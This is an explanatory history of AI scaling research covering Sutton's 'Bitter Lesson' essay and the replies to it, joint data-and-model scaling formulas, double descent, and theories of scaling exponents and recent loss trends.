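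Percentage scores near the top of a scale also hide improvement. Nvidia's twelvefold enlargement of BERT raised its MultiNLI score by only 1.7 points, but that removed about a sixth of the remaining errors. On the harder RACE test, it removed more than a third. Perplexity gave steadier evidence of improvement, but nobody knew what a model with a perplexity of five could do that one with a perplexity of ten could not.

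GPT-2 was the exception, since Radford and colleagues opened their paper by saying they wanted to move from "narrow experts" towards "competent generalists". They also admitted that its zero-shot performance was "still far from use-able", and that it often answered a "who" question by picking a name from the document. Judged by its scores, the model was bad at many things. The case for taking it more seriously depended on extending the trend across its four sizes, which few people did until GPT-3. Even Amodei was unsure. He told Patel that when he first saw the effects of scaling in 2019, he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that it would lead to the kind of powerful AI he now expects, which he believed was far higher than other people's estimates.

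## The Bitter Lesson essay of March 2019 and its critics

A month after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Rich Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay arguing that general methods with more computation had repeatedly overtaken clever design in AI. Sutton had co-written the standard textbook on reinforcement learning and worked at the University of Alberta and DeepMind. Sutton (2019) wrote that the biggest lesson of 70 years of research was that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". The essay contains no measurements and does not mention language models. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, he said he had written versions of it at least a year earlier. He was responding to decades of experience, particularly with symbolic AI, rather than to any recent result.

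### Falling prices and built-in knowledge

Sutton starts with the price of computation, which had fallen exponentially for decades, but researchers tend to plan projects as if their computers will never get faster. On a fixed computer, one of the few ways to improve a program is to add human knowledge of the subject, such as a chess master's rules of thumb. This helps at first, and researchers enjoy doing it. But if the price of computation halves every two years, the same money buys about a thousand times as much after twenty years. A program that can use the extra computation to get better results then overtakes one that can't.

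Sutton named two kinds of method, search (trying out many possibilities) and learning, that seem to improve indefinitely with more computation. He saw no reason in principle why a program could not combine them with human knowledge. But he thought that in practice researchers have limited time and become attached to one approach, and that built-in knowledge makes programs more complicated and less able to use general methods.

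The essay mixes history, forecast and advice. Sutton claimed that researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems, made early gains, levelled off, and then lost to methods based on search and learning. He predicted that this would keep happening. He advised researchers to stop giving AI systems simple theories of space, objects, other agents or symmetries, and to build only general methods that can discover such things. Someone can accept the history and still reject the advice. For example, a company that needs a working product in three years may do best by building in knowledge, even if that knowledge will be obsolete in twenty.

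OpenAI's measurements from the year before also suggest that training runs had grown mostly because developers paid for more chips, and much less because of the falling prices Sutton cited. General methods could therefore overtake specialised ones much sooner than falling prices alone would allow. But Sutton wrote that more computation "inevitably becomes available", whereas rising budgets depend on investors and, as Ryan Carey had calculated in 2018, run into limits.

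### Chess, Go, speech and vision

Sutton's first example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions. Researchers who had tried to build human understanding of chess into their programs complained that brute force was not a general strategy.

In rough notes on the essay, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen concluded that Deep Blue was a hybrid that combined search with a great deal of human understanding. It searched about 200 million positions a second but judged them using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert analysis of games that its predecessors had lost. One feature gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by its own pawn if that pawn might soon capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's developers said this feature was critically important in the second game of the match.

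DeepMind's AlphaZero is a better example for Sutton, because it learned chess, Go and shogi from the rules and self-play. Nielsen guessed, admitting he had no evidence, that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. Compute figures support him. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero at Go using roughly 230 petaflop/s-days, about an eighth of AlphaGo Zero's training compute. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 performed about 10^12 operations a second and would have needed more than 600 years to do the same training. AlphaZero learned chess much faster than Go, but even a hundredth of the Go compute would have taken six years.

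Go is Sutton's strongest case. Programmers spent decades trying to use human knowledge of the game to avoid search, and he considered all of that work irrelevant or worse once programs could search effectively at scale. AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero fit the pattern he described. The original AlphaGo learned from fewer examples because it began with human games, but AlphaGo Zero, which did not use them, ended up stronger.

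Sutton's speech recognition example was a competition that DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of an unseen sequence of states and estimate the probabilities from recordings. The statistical approach won, and deep learning later reduced the role of human knowledge further.

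Speech recognition is weaker evidence that computation alone drives progress. Baidu's Deep Speech 2 got much of its accuracy from additional recordings, which need transcripts. Sutton mentioned "huge training sets" but credited computation.

Sutton's last case was computer vision. Early programs looked for edges or solid shapes, or used hand-designed descriptions of small image patches. He wrote that modern networks used none of these, only convolution and a few kinds of invariance. Several critics replied that convolution was itself a large piece of human knowledge.

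### When built-in knowledge sets a ceiling

The learning-curve formula makes Sutton's claim about plateaus more precise. Suppose that hand-written rules give a program an error of 20% + 10%·C^−0.2, where C is the available compute relative to today's. A general network starts with a much higher error, 60%·C^−0.2, but has no floor:

| Compute | Program with hand-written rules | General network |
|---|---|---|
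| Today's | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| 10 times | 26.3% | 37.9% |
| 100 times | 24.0% | 23.9% |
| 1,000 times | 22.5% | 15.1% |
| 10,000 times | 21.6% | 9.5% |

The general network catches up at about 100 times today's compute. Compute would grow that much in 13 years at the pace of Moore's law, or in less than two at the pace OpenAI measured. Nielsen complained that the word "ultimately" in Sutton's claim could mean five years, twenty or a hundred, and so offers no guidance about what to work on now. As this example shows, putting a date on the claim would require knowing both curves and how fast compute will grow, and Sutton estimated neither.

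Some built-in knowledge does not limit how much a program can improve with more compute. Baidu's researchers had found that better network designs lowered the error at every dataset size without changing the slope of the learning curve. If the hand-written rules in the example gave an error of 30%·C^−0.2, the program would have half the general network's error at any level of compute.

One reader made a similar distinction in a comment on Rodney Brooks's reply to Sutton. The reader wrote that researchers should build in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions but not correct ones, although how to do this is far from obvious. A rule that a rook is always worth five pawns rules out some correct judgements, so a program that keeps it will make some mistakes however much it is scaled up.

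### Brooks and Whiteson on human design

Brooks, a roboticist who had led MIT's AI laboratory, replied to Sutton's essay six days later with *A Better Lesson*. He argued that deep learning had changed where human ingenuity was needed without reducing the need for it. People still had to choose an architecture and a training method for most problems, and they encoded what they wanted a network to learn in the labels of its training set. He called it "sleight of hand" to ignore this work.

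Brooks's main example was convolution. A convolutional layer applies one small grid of parameters at every position in an image, so a network that learns to detect a cat's ear in one corner can detect it anywhere. For a black-and-white image of 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 in total), a layer that connects every input pixel to every output pixel needs about 2.5 billion parameters and as many multiplications. A convolution with a three-by-three grid needs nine parameters and about 450,000 multiplications. Brooks was right that making a network learn this regularity would take orders of magnitude more parameters and computation.

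Brooks also thought that image networks had too little built-in knowledge. People see a stop sign as red under almost any light, an ability called colour constancy. A network for self-driving cars had mistaken a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, which is white. He argued that tens of millions of training images had not been enough to teach networks how the colour of a pixel relates to the colour of an object.

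Shimon Whiteson, an Oxford researcher, argued on Twitter that state-of-the-art systems still contained human ideas, such as convolution in image networks and recurrence in LSTMs. He thought researchers had tried many ways of building in knowledge and discarded the 99% that failed, and that the remaining 1% mattered as much as the computing power. The newsletter Dynamically Typed quoted him at the time in *A Turing Award for deep learning*. *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (2020) adds that no amount of computation then available could make a plain fully connected network classify ImageNet, and that simple recurrent networks did far worse than Transformers at language modelling even with much more compute and data.

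Sutton doesn't dispute that design matters. He told Sequoia Capital that "you need fancy algorithms", provided they improve with computation. On this reading, he objects to building in knowledge about a subject, not to better ways of learning about it, which removes much of the disagreement. But the original essay lists symmetries among the things researchers should not build in, and convolution builds in a symmetry, since shifting an object across the image shifts the layer's output in the same way.

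Brooks's point about labels was already becoming dated. GPT-2 had learned from unlabeled web pages, and many of the largest vision models later learned without labels too. But people had written the web pages, and this became the main issue when the argument turned to language models.

### How Transformers replaced convolutions

Google researchers tested the value of convolution in 2020 with the Vision Transformer. They cut each image into patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, and fed them to a Transformer as if they were words. The network has to learn for itself that neighbouring patches are usually related.

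The Vision Transformer did worse than convolutional networks of similar size when the researchers pretrained it on ImageNet alone, but better when they pretrained it on JFT-300M. Its largest version reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 87.5% for Google's Big Transfer, a convolutional network pretrained on the same images. The knowledge built into convolutional networks was no longer needed once data were plentiful, as Sutton's essay would suggest. Transformers had already replaced recurrent networks in language modelling, so both of the ideas that Whiteson had named as survivors lost their central place.

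Convolution had not reached its performance limit when Transformers began to replace it. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind pretrained convolutional networks on about four billion images and reached 90.4% on ImageNet, roughly equal to Vision Transformers with similar compute. Convolution had become unnecessary at large scale, but it wasn't harmful. The Transformer probably also spread for practical reasons, because one design could handle both text and images. The Transformer is itself a human invention, which supports Whiteson's account of how the field makes progress.

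Some researchers expect vision systems to lose still more of their built-in knowledge. *Re-reading The Bitter Lesson* describes Vincent Sitzmann's forecast that something a network learns will replace even explicit camera geometry, the position and direction of a camera in three-dimensional space. The post also cautions that computation needs data to work on.

### Symmetries and scarce data

The best counterexamples to Sutton's advice come from physics. Nielsen quotes Kyle Cranmer, a physicist who uses machine learning, as saying that ordinary deep learning is close to hopeless for some problems but works once researchers build in the right symmetries. Cranmer suspected that learning without those symmetries might take exponentially more data and compute.

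His example was lattice field theory, in which physicists represent space and time as a grid. Some quantities in these theories can change independently at every grid point without changing the physics. With only two options at each of 100 points, a single physical state has roughly 2^100, or 10^30, equivalent descriptions. That is too many for a network to learn the equivalence by seeing examples of them all, but a physicist can build it into the network's design.

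Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and mentioned protein folding and computer graphics as other fields where known symmetries had produced rapid progress. He thought the bitter lesson applied more where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

Protein folding has since become a less convincing example. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, published in 2021, contained a component whose results did not depend on how the protein was rotated. AlphaFold 3 dropped it in 2024, and its developers trained the network on randomly rotated structures instead. Rotation is a comparatively easy symmetry to learn, because three angles describe any rotation, while in Cranmer's example every grid point adds more symmetries. AlphaFold 3 did keep other biological knowledge, including comparisons with related proteins.

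Max Welling, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam and the chipmaker Qualcomm, replied to Sutton in April 2019. Welling argued that human knowledge matters most when data are scarce, because it has to supply what is missing from the data. He was also defending his own research, which according to TWIML AI included networks with symmetries of the kind used in physics. The Vision Transformer results fit his argument as well as Sutton's, since convolution helped with a million images but was not needed with 300 million.

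A developer therefore needs to know whether enough data will ever exist. *Headroom for AI development* gives several cases where it may not, including demonstrations for robots, models adapted to one person, and translation from a language the system has just encountered. More computation helps in these cases only if a system can generate useful data itself or transfer what it has learned elsewhere.

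Nielsen also objected that Sutton considered only problems people call AI. He noted that nobody used deep learning to build operating systems or pocket calculators, and that human insight had contributed more than Moore's law to factoring large integers. He thought deep learning might take over such work only after decades, if ever. His distinction has since become less clear. Amodei told Patel in 2026 that AI models were writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic, but the programs they write are still ordinary symbolic software, which follows fixed rules as a calculator does.

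### Cost, energy and Moore's law

Brooks also disputed Sutton's assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper. Only very large companies could afford to train many of the latest networks, and he did not think research could continue that way. Self-driving cars used about 2,500 watts for computation, while a human brain uses 20. Moore's law was slowing, and some chip designers reported that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was going from one year to twenty. Specialised chips could compensate, but he expected them to suit only particular kinds of network, so each new problem would require new hardware.

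He was right that the largest experiments would become too expensive for universities, but the rest of his forecast has been less accurate. Epoch AI's estimate of recent prices implies that the cost of computation has halved about every 22 months. Chips for neural networks also turned out to be fairly general, because the same matrix multiplications are used for language, images and many other tasks.

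Nielsen expected Moore's law to weaken gradually, but guessed that computation per dollar might still improve a millionfold over the next few decades. At the recent rate, that would take 36 years. He noted that few organisations at the time would pay more than a few thousand dollars to train a network, and said he would not be surprised if many became willing to pay millions. His expectation about spending was a better guide to the following years than Sutton's emphasis on prices, though it was too cautious about the largest developers.

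Energy use remains a fair objection, and Sutton seems to accept it. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with current technology. Sutton replied that under Moore's law, a doubling every 18 months gives a hundredfold improvement in ten years.

### Are language models a case of the lesson?

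Sutton was less sure than many people that the success of large language models had proved him right. When Patel asked him about this in *Richard Sutton*, in September 2025, he answered that language models clearly use massive computation, but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually, which would make language models another example of the human-knowledge approach losing.

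Sutton argued that a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, not what will happen if it acts. It has no goal in the outside world and does not adjust its parameters when something unexpected happens. Animals learn by trying things and observing the consequences, and he considered imitation and schooling a small addition to this.

Patel suggested that imitation could be a starting point for learning from experience. Reinforcement learning had already taken language models to a gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to planning with known rules, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. He said that in every earlier case researchers could also have started with human knowledge and added scalable methods later, but those who tried became locked into the human-knowledge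 approach.

*The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* objects that starting from nothing would mean repeating the work of evolution and culture, which would take an enormous amount of compute. Carey's lowest estimate for simulating the evolution of nervous systems was about 600 trillion times the training compute of Grok 4. This overstates what Sutton's approach would need, since people would design the learning algorithm and could copy a trained system instead of starting again each time, but it explains why developers prefer to begin with text.

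Dario Amodei disagreed with Sutton's objection when Patel raised it in February 2026. Amodei said that his hypothesis about scaling, which he had written before *The Bitter Lesson* appeared, was basically the same as Sutton's. He had seen performance in mathematics contests and many other tasks rise steadily with the amount of reinforcement learning, as it had with pretraining.

Patel asked why a system with a human-like ability to learn would need so much data and separate training environments for skills such as using a spreadsheet. Amodei called the difference in data a puzzle, but guessed that it didn't matter. A language model starts with random parameters, while a human brain starts with structure that evolution supplied, so pretraining may partly replace evolution as well as childhood learning. Once trained, a model can learn quickly from material in its prompt. He said the training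 environments were meant to produce skills that generalize, as varied web text had done for GPT-2.

This answers the complaint about inefficiency better than the complaint about continual learning. A model loses what it learned from a prompt once the prompt is gone, unless other software saves it. Javed pointed out to Sequoia Capital that the coding company Cursor updates some models from users' behaviour, but only by pooling data from many people. Updating a model on one person's experience tends to erase what it learned earlier. Sutton and Javed think better algorithms can fix this. They are building a company on that belief, so they have a financial interest in the limits of present models.

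Sutton also claimed in the Sequoia interview that no system in the field learns a model of its world and then plans with it. DeepMind's MuZero, which learns a model of a game and plans with it, is a counterexample, and so is GPT-6 Astra's play in the ARC-AGI-3 games. These games are small artificial worlds, and GPT-6 Astra kept its discoveries in text rather than in its parameters. But the two examples weaken his argument that a system trained to imitate people cannot learn from the results of its own actions.

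### Whose knowledge counts

*The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) approaches the same question from the perspective of language processing. Anna Rogers distinguishes two readings of the essay. The soft reading is that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation, and the hard reading is that scale is all anyone needs. She doubts that many language researchers hold the hard version, and she argues that language models do not support the soft one either.

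Sutton's essay discusses the knowledge that researchers build into their programs but not the knowledge in the training data, an omission Rogers calls a loophole. A Go program can generate an unlimited number of games, and the rules always give a correct result. But people have to write text, its quality depends on their motives, and developers must work with whatever exists. Rogers compares choosing hundreds of training examples of a pattern to the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand. On this view, scaling made the field more dependent on human knowledge and gave researchers less control over it.

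Developers' behaviour supports Rogers on the importance of data. They spend much effort filtering text and choosing data mixtures that improve benchmark scores, and Patel and Han found in experiments that better datasets had improved efficiency more than better model recipes. Her example of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, is less convincing. OpenAI had privileged access to the problems when it reported results on them, and Rogers takes this as a sign that task-specific human knowledge is still the best strategy. She does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems, and she notes that Google's Gemini 3 later did better without such access.

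Rogers also argues that synthetic text cannot remove the dependence. It can teach a model the form of a summary or an answer, but the facts must keep coming from people. Sutton agrees, and told Sequoia Capital that relying on synthetic data was "a big mistake", because a simulated world is always much smaller than the real one. The argument is persuasive for facts such as a customer's preferences or how a particular motor wears out, but much less so for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer and a model can learn from its own attempts. The AI proofs of 2026 went beyond anything people had written down, so human text need not be an upper limit. But the models still started from human mathematics, so the proofs are not evidence that a model could do without human text.

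### The essay as a guide to prediction

In March 2019 a reader could have drawn two opposite forecasts about GPT-2 from Sutton's argument. One was that larger models should keep improving, because next-word prediction is a general learning method that can use more computation. The other was that GPT-2 should level off and lose to a system that learned from experience, because it learned by imitating people. Sutton now accepts both descriptions of language models. He told Sequoia Capital that they were a positive example of the lesson at first, because they allowed enormous scaling, and will become a negative one as the supply of text runs out.

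Sutton argued that methods which keep improving with computation will win if computation keeps growing, but the essay alone cannot show which methods those are. The measurements by Baidu and OpenAI were more useful for this purpose, because they gave slopes that anyone could extend to larger models. Sutton gave no slopes, and he chose only successes as his cases. He did not count the general methods that failed to improve with more computation, or the fields where specialised methods stayed ahead.

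The forecast also depends on what people decide to measure. Katherine Bailey argued in *The Wrong Classroom* (2019) that researchers first chose chess as a test because they assumed that winning required human-like thought. A well-defined test favours search and learning, which may pass it without such thought. This matters little for speech recognition, where people want the ability being tested, but it matters more when the goal is general intelligence, as François Chollet argued the same year.

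The essay's advice has held up well. A researcher who followed it in 2019 would have avoided hand-written grammars, worked on methods that could use a thousand times more compute, and been well prepared for GPT-3. But that researcher would not have known when GPT-3 was coming, and might have ignored the training text. Sutton told Patel that the lesson was an observation about one period of 70 years and need not apply to the next 70. His more specific forecast, that systems that keep learning from experience will overtake language models, is still unresolved. He and Javed hope to have much better algorithms for continual learning within a couple of years.

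## Formulas for data and model size together, 2019

A developer who accepted Sutton's advice in 2019 still had to decide how large a network to train. Baidu's learning curves helped only partly, because each point came from the best network for that amount of data, which the researchers had found by training many candidates. The curves do not show how much worse a network half that size would have done, or whether to spend more money on data or on a larger network. A developer would also have to repeat the search at full scale, where training each candidate takes a lot of compute.

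In September 2019, Rosenfeld and colleagues published what was, to their knowledge, the first formula to cover both data and model size.

### Two power laws and a constant

The researchers trained networks of several sizes on several amounts of data, in every combination. With the dataset fixed, a larger network lowered the error as a power law until the error levelled off at a height that depended on the dataset. With the network fixed, more data had the same effect, and the error levelled off at a height that depended on the network. A sum has both properties:

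e = a·D^(−x) + b·N^(−y) + c

Here D is the number of training examples and N is the number of parameters. The formula splits the error floor into b·N^(−y), which is due to limited capacity, and c, the irreducible error.

Suppose the error is 20%·D^(−0.3) + 20%·N^(−0.3) + 5%, with D and N measured relative to today's, and suppose that training compute is proportional to D × N. A developer can spend extra compute on more data alone, or enlarge both by the same factor:

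| Compute | More data only | Data and model enlarged equally |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 100 times | 30.0% | 25.0% |
| 10,000 times | 26.3% | 15.0% |
| 1 million times | 25.3% | 10.0% |

Someone who saw only the middle column would conclude that the task's irreducible error is about 25%, when it is 5%. Enlarging only the network would give the same misleading numbers in this example.

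The sum fails when there is very little data or the network is tiny, because it then gives errors far worse than guessing. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore put it inside a second formula, which they wrote with a complex number but which is equivalent to

error = g·e / √(e² + η²)

where g is the error rate from guessing and η sets the point at which learning begins to show. If e is ten times η, the error is 99.5% of the guessing level. If the two are equal, it is 71%. Once e is a tenth of η or less, the error is nearly proportional to e, so the power laws take over. The researchers chose this shape for convenience and did not claim that it was the true one.

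### Predicting large runs from small ones

They tested the formula on six image datasets and three text datasets:

| Data | Full training set | Network | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.2 million images | ResNet-50 | 6,200 to 25.5 million |
| Five smaller image sets | 5,640 to 60,000 images | Wide ResNet | 2,700 to 11 or 45 million |
| Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 | 0.9 and 2 million words | LSTM | 4,900 to 20 million |
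| WikiText-103 | 100 million words | Transformer-XL | 10,000 to 41 million |

The smallest samples were 1/64 of ImageNet and 1/32 of the other datasets. The researchers changed a network's size mostly by changing its width. They kept every training setting fixed, so when they made a prediction for a large network, they also knew exactly how to build and train it.

For each dataset, they fitted a formula with five or six adjustable numbers to 42 to 49 combinations of data and model size. To test it, they repeatedly fitted the formula to nine-tenths of the combinations and predicted the results for the rest. The average prediction error was below 1% on every dataset, with a standard deviation below 5%. The standard deviation is the better measure of accuracy, since overestimates and underestimates cancel in the average. The formula fitted about as well when they varied depth instead of width,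 and when they tried two other image architectures and a different optimizer.

In a harder test, they extrapolated from small runs to larger ones. On ImageNet they used 20 runs with at most a sixteenth of the full number of parameters and at most an eighth of the images to predict the error for the six combinations of model and data size that were larger in both respects. The predictions differed from the measured errors by 4.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. On WikiText-103 the average difference was 0.5%.

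This was good evidence that small experiments can replace a compute-heavy search, but the extrapolation was short. It covered a factor of 8 in data and 16 in parameters, far less than the jump from GPT-1 to T5. The method also fails if all the small runs perform close to chance, because their results then contain almost no information about the slope. Keeping the training settings fixed is another weakness, since Baidu's researchers had found that larger networks need different settings.

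### Overfitting and double descent

The joint formula assumes that error never rises as a network grows. Rosenfeld and colleagues noted that the errors they measured did eventually rise, at a network size that differed between datasets.

Most statisticians would have expected such a rise. In the standard account, a model with too few parameters misses real patterns, while one with too many overfits, meaning that it also fits the noise in its training examples. Test error therefore follows a U shape as models grow, and the best size is in the middle. One textbook warned that "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data". Yet engineers routinely trained networks to zero error and got good results.

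In December 2018, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues showed in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* that the U-shaped curve of test error against model size can be the left-hand part of a longer curve. Test error peaks at the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can first fit every training example exactly. As the model grows past this threshold, test error falls again, usually to below the bottom of the U. They named this pattern double descent.

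In one experiment, they trained networks with a single hidden layer on 4,000 handwritten digits in ten classes. A network needs roughly one parameter per example per class to fit such data exactly, so they expected the threshold at 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units, and found it there. In another experiment, with 10,000 digits and a simpler type of model, the model at the threshold was no better than guessing, while much larger models did better than the best small one.

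At the threshold, a model is just flexible enough to fit all its examples, so it has to take whatever shape fits them, however contorted. A larger model can fit the same examples in many ways, and common training methods seem to favour the smoother ones. Belkin and colleagues illustrated this with curves through ten points. A model with 4,000 random features gave a visibly smoother curve than one with 40, and its coefficients were less than a quarter as large by the measure they used. This preference for smoothness is an inductive bias, which helps only because smooth solutions suit most real problems.

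Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues, including OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever, extended the result to modern deep networks in December 2019. They replaced the parameter count with effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes their hypothesis that when effective complexity is close to the size of the training set, increasing it can either lower or raise test error. Longer training also increases effective complexity, so test error can rise and then fall again during a single run.

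More data can also make a network perform worse. By the rule for the digit experiment, a network with 40,000 parameters is well past the threshold with 2,000 examples but at the peak with 4,000. This is one way a learning curve can contradict a simple power law.

Double descent removed a theoretical objection to very large networks, but it explains little of the progress from scale between 2017 and 2019. Belkin and colleagues calculated that fitting ImageNet exactly might take about a billion parameters, more than most image networks had, and thought the old U-shaped curve described those networks better. GPT-2 had not fitted its training text either. A larger model helps in these cases because the smaller one has not learned everything that can be learned from the data. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) likewise found, in experiments on modular addition,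 that smaller training sets tend to produce double descent.

Later work also made double descent seem less specific to neural networks. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) lists related work going back to 1989, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces the double descent curve with a linear model. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) questions the practical relevance of double descent, partly because the number of parameters may be a poor measure of a network's complexity.

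Kaplan and colleagues looked for this kind of transition in their language models and did not see one. They stopped each run when test loss stopped improving, which can hide the peak, and their largest dataset was big enough that most of their models hardly overfitted.

### The formulas of September 2019 and January 2020

The OpenAI team's own joint formula is

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(0.076/0.103) + D_c/D]^0.103

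where L is the cross-entropy loss, D is the number of tokens, and N_c and D_c are fitted constants of 6.4 × 10^13 and 1.8 × 10^13. With unlimited data it becomes a power law in parameters, and with an unlimited model it becomes a power law in data. The data exponent differs slightly from the −0.095 that the team gave for data alone, because they fitted both factors at once.

For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 22 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.31. Ten times the data would lower it to 2.26, ten times the parameters to 2.09, and both together to 1.92. Enlarging the model was therefore the better choice, though a lack of data would limit further gains if only the model kept growing. The team calculated that a model eight times as large needs about five times the data to keep the penalty from limited data constant.

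Baidu's measurements had implied the opposite relationship. In its word models, a network ten times as large was the best choice only with about 28 times as much data, whereas OpenAI's formula gives 5.5 times. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out this disagreement. Part of it may arise because Baidu looked for the best network for each dataset, while OpenAI looked for the amount of data that keeps a given network from overfitting.

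Kaplan and colleagues described Rosenfeld and colleagues' formula as similar to theirs, and added that the paper had appeared after they completed their own work. The two studies compare as follows:

| | September 2019 | January 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Images and text | Text |
| Networks | Mostly convolutional networks and LSTMs, one Transformer | Mostly Transformers |
| Largest model | 45 million parameters | 1.5 billion |
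| Largest dataset | 100 million words | 23 billion tokens |
| Range of data | 32- to 64-fold | About 1,000-fold |
| Irreducible error | A fitted constant | None fitted |
| Law for training compute | None | Loss falls with an exponent of −0.050 |

The idea of a joint formula and a test on a Transformer were thus already public. OpenAI's main additions were a far wider range and a measured law for compute. OpenAI also had a second formula, which gave loss as a function of model size and training steps, and used it to derive a rule for dividing a compute budget. Under that rule, developers should stop training when the loss is still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach.

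Rosenfeld and colleagues had come close to a budget rule as well. In their discussion they asked how to reach a given error with the smallest product of model size and data, and found the condition

x·a·D^(−x) = y·b·N^(−y)

The best model size therefore grows as compute to the power x/(x + y). If x and y are equal, as in the example above, model and data should grow at the same rate. But the researchers offered this as an illustration and did not work out any budgets.

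Their version has held up better than OpenAI's in one respect. OpenAI's rule adds data so slowly that, at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, its compute law predicts a lower loss than its data law allows. Kaplan and colleagues noticed the contradiction and said the laws must break down by that point. They speculated that models might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text. The largest known training run has since used several hundred times that much compute. Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 formula, described in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024), returned to adding separate terms for parameters and data, and led them to recommend increasing both about equally.

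### What sets the exponents

None of these formulas explains its exponents. Hestness and colleagues thought the exponent probably depended on the problem or its data, and called for theorists to try again to explain it. Kaplan and colleagues mentioned a rough interpretation from older statistical methods, in which the exponent's magnitude is the inverse of the number of relevant features in the data.

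Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan developed this idea later in 2020. An image contains thousands of numbers, but realistic images vary in far fewer ways, say d. Suppose a network with N parameters divides this d-dimensional space into about N regions, each about N^(−1/d) across, and fits a flat surface in each. The gap between a flat surface and a smooth curved one grows as the square of the region's width, so a loss that squares the gap grows as the fourth power. The loss is therefore proportional to N^(−4/d). An exponent of −0.076 would mean that text varies in about 53 ways, which is hard to check because researchers don't agree on how to count them.

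Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2023. They supposed that a network learns many separate skills, starting with those that are useful most often. If the frequency with which skills are useful follows a power law, as word frequency does, then the remaining loss also falls as a power law as the network learns more skills. The average loss would then fall smoothly even though the network learns individual skills suddenly.

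A 2025 theory from Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore starts from the idea that a language model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their representations overlap and interfere. The average interference falls in inverse proportion to the model's width. When the overlap is strong, the loss does too, largely regardless of how common each concept is.

All three theories produce a straight line on a logarithmic plot, so finding such a line does not show which theory is right. They differ in what should change the slope. In the first, simpler data should make it steeper. In the second, a different mixture of skills should change it. In the third, neither should matter much when overlap is strong.

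### Whether better methods change the slope

Hestness and colleagues had found that better model designs lowered the learning curve without making it steeper. They suspected that steeper curves would require changes to the data, such as filtering. Ben Sorscher and colleagues supported this in 2022. They showed in theory, and to some extent in experiments on images, that keeping only the most informative examples as the dataset grows can make error fall faster than the usual power law.

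Architecture can matter more than Baidu's comparison of recurrent networks suggested. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as Transformers of the same size, but predicted later tokens less accurately.

Many newer methods help more as training compute grows. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network, might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. An advantage that grows this way changes the slope only slightly. If the older design had an exponent of −0.050, the new one's would average about −0.056 over that range.

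In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's pretraining losses on the company's own code to propose loss as a shared measure for safety limits. Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 released models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards.

These are slopes against time, whereas a scaling exponent is a slope against compute or data. Loss could fall faster over time because the exponent changed, because improvements lowered the whole curve, or because OpenAI resumed enlarging its training runs after a pause. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw argues for a combination of the last two. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once.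 If gw is right, the slow and fast periods should be averaged. METR's two lines imply an average fall of 0.04 to 0.05 a year since GPT-3.5, about twice the earlier rate rather than seven times.

The flat period before 2026 fits this account. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to fall clearly with GPT-5.3. He also reports doubts about the measurements, because the test set is small and OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the change in trend is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

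Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Both companies plotted loss by date, so outsiders cannot calculate an exponent from either chart. A company could determine whether its new methods made the curve steeper or only lowered it by training small and large models with both its old and new methods. The curve is steeper if the share of compute saved grows with model size, and only lower if that share is the same at every size. Davidson has asked AI companies to publish such comparisons.

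## Researchers who expected scaling to work before 2020

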